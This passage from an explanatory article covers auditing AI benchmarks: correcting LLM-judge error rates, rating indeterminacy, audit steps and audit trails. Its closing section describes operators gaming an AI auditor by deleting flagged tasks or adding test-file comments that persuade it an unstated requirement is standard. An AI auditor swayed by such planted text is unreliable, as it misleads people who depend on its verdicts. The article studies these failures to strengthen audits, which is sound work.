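ρ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the experts', which also limits how far a judge can reduce the number of labels needed. If experts label 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks, adding the AI's verdicts makes the estimate about as precise as 81 expert labels alone would when ρ² is 0.4, and 62 when ρ² is 0.2. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends using an AI judge if ρ² is at least 0.4 and dropping it if ρ² is below 0.2, where the gain may be almost nothing. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, gives no corrected results with fewer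 than 15.

The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a yes-or-no judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human raters, which researchers often call "almost perfect". About 37% of tests on its raw scores still found a difference where none existed, instead of the intended 5%. On rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that a small, consistent bias looks like a real difference when the judge has little random error.

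The labels used for the correction also have to be separate from any used to improve the AI's prompt. Otherwise the prompt will suit those tasks, and the AI will seem more accurate than it is.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares error-rate correction with prediction-powered methods, and Fiedler cites it as showing that PPI++ is more precise for yes-or-no verdicts. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) develops a test that limits the chance of a false positive even with a small set of human labels. This test would suit a service that certifies benchmarks as having fewer than, say, 10% faulty tasks.

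*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) instead puts an interval around each individual score, aiming to include the human score about 90% of the time. A wide interval is a reason to ask an expert. But a service can't simply add those difficult cases to the random sample, because they would make the AI look worse than it usually is.

### When experts disagree

All these methods assume that experts can say whether a task is faulty, but sometimes both answers are reasonable. Suppose a task asks for "average income" and its tests accept only the mean. An expert could call the task faulty because the median is also an average, or sound because most analysts would use the mean.

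*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "rating indeterminacy". It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater may accept several answers. Making the rater choose one hides that uncertainty. For example, an expert and an AI auditor might both think the income task could reasonably be rated either "sound" or "faulty". If the expert chooses "sound" and the auditor "faulty", the comparison counts an error that neither of them made.

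Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. They tested how this would change the choice of AI judge on 11 rating tasks. In detecting toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh when raters had to choose one answer. When raters could select several, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* adds a ninth model and reports a largest loss of 31% from the usual method.

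The existing human data contained only single choices, so these figures depend on the researchers' simulation of which other answers people would have accepted. The loss could be different if people had actually given multiple answers. The AI judges did answer in both formats, though, and they varied a great deal in how they settled doubtful cases.

Collecting multiple answers for every item may be unnecessary. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to recover most of the benefit. Another option is to add a "maybe" category with clear instructions for when to use it.

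For an audit, this means reporting two fault rates. If experts check 100 tasks and find 20 clearly faulty, 65 clearly sound and 15 that could be either, the fault rate is 20%, or 35% if the unclear tasks are counted as faulty. More labels would make both figures more precise but wouldn't remove the difference between them. A hospital relying on a safety benchmark might use the higher figure, while a developer deciding which tasks to repair first might start with the 20 clearly faulty ones.

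### Steps for a ranking service

A service that ranks leaderboards could combine these methods as follows:

1. State the decision that the ranking is for, and how the ranking will treat doubtful tasks.
2. Collect the provenance of each score. The bill of materials that Zhao and colleagues propose would cover much of this. For an arena, the service also needs the number of private variants each provider tested. It should show missing information as missing, without guessing a value.
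3. Run statistical checks and AI auditors on every benchmark, and fix the auditor's prompt before experts label anything.
4. Give experts a random sample of both flagged and unflagged tasks. They should reach their own verdicts before seeing the auditor's.
5. Send the findings to each leaderboard's operator, and publish the reply alongside them.
6. Publish ranges and tiers instead of bare ranks. Arawjo's software, for instance, groups statistically tied entries into "rank bands".
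7. Repeat the audit on a schedule, and whenever the tasks, tests or rules change.

A service is most likely to make a mistake when trying to save money in the fourth step, by checking only the flagged tasks. On benchmark A, about 76% of the flags are correct, but about 8% of the unflagged tasks are also faulty. These 57 unflagged tasks make up a fifth of all the faults. A service can check a larger share of the flagged tasks than of the unflagged ones, as long as it weights the results to match the whole benchmark.

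It is worth waiting for leaderboard operators to reply because auditors also make mistakes. For example, Arena's reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified a real weakness in the paper's training experiment. Publishing the audit and the reply together also helps when the service has a conflict of interest.

Checking 200 tasks from each of the 168 benchmarks in Auto Benchmark Audit would still take 33,600 expert reviews, nearly as many as reading every task. Checking 30 from each would take 5,040, but the margin of error for a benchmark like A would be about 12 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a benchmark with 10% faulty tasks from one with 45%, but not to rank all 168. A service with a limited budget could start with 30 labels per benchmark and add more only where the wider margin would affect someone's decision.

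### An audit trail for each score

Outsiders can check a service's work only if they can see it. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), Jatin Ganhotra proposes a simple rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". A score should come with a record of:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated requirements its tests impose
- what its makers did to limit contamination
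- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark known to be cleaner.

The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", but published nothing about how it built or checked the test.

An audit trail would let outsiders check OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and stopped recommending it. OpenAI reported that its AI pipeline had flagged 200 tasks as broken (27.4%), while human reviewers identified 249 (34.1%). If the human verdicts are right, the pipeline found at most 200 of the 249 broken tasks, so its sensitivity was at most about 80%. It could be much lower, because some of the 200 may have been false alarms. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI didn't publish its labels for each task, so outsiders can't calculate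 the pipeline's error rates or rescore models on the sound tasks.

Publishing everything would reveal the hidden requirements, which would help developers pass the tests without improving their models. An operator could instead give the full record to an independent auditor straight away and publish it when the benchmark is retired.

Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 added a warning about memorization to its SWE-bench Pro score, but still reported the score.

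### Preparing for the audit

Once a ranking affects which leaderboards people use, operators will try to do well in it. An operator that runs an AI auditor in advance and fixes the real faults improves the benchmark. But an operator could also delete or reword tasks until the auditor stops flagging faults, which would change the auditor's error rates.

If benchmark A's operator deletes all 300 flagged tasks, an auditor that repeats its earlier verdicts will flag nothing. With the old error rates, the correction then gives (0 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70, or −14%, which is impossible. Experts who sampled the remaining 700 tasks would find about 8% of them faulty. The benchmark has improved, but the operator has also deleted 71 sound tasks. If those were unusually difficult, the benchmark may now be less useful for comparing strong models.

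Rewording can be worse than deleting. For example, an operator might add a comment to the test file saying that an unstated requirement is standard practice. This could persuade an auditor that reads the file, but it wouldn't help a model that sees only the instructions.

Some other checks are easy to satisfy without improving anything. An operator can add a paragraph about contamination to earn a point on a checklist, ask users for likes, or drop questions that make the benchmark disagree with its rivals. Keeping the audit criteria private would make these tactics harder, but it would also make it harder for operators to challenge unfair results.

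Operators will find it much harder to prepare for experts checking a fresh random sample of tasks. The service draws the sample only after the operator has submitted a frozen version of the benchmark. Since any task might be chosen, the operator can reliably do well only by reducing the number of faults. Each re-audit needs a new sample, because the operator will have repaired the tasks that experts criticised last time and may have left the others alone.

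Tests that anyone can run also resist this kind of preparation, since rewording a description doesn't change whether a program works. Comparisons with results the operator doesn't control, such as how well models perform in real jobs, resist it too. Deleting awkward questions won't make a benchmark's scores predict those results better unless the questions were bad.
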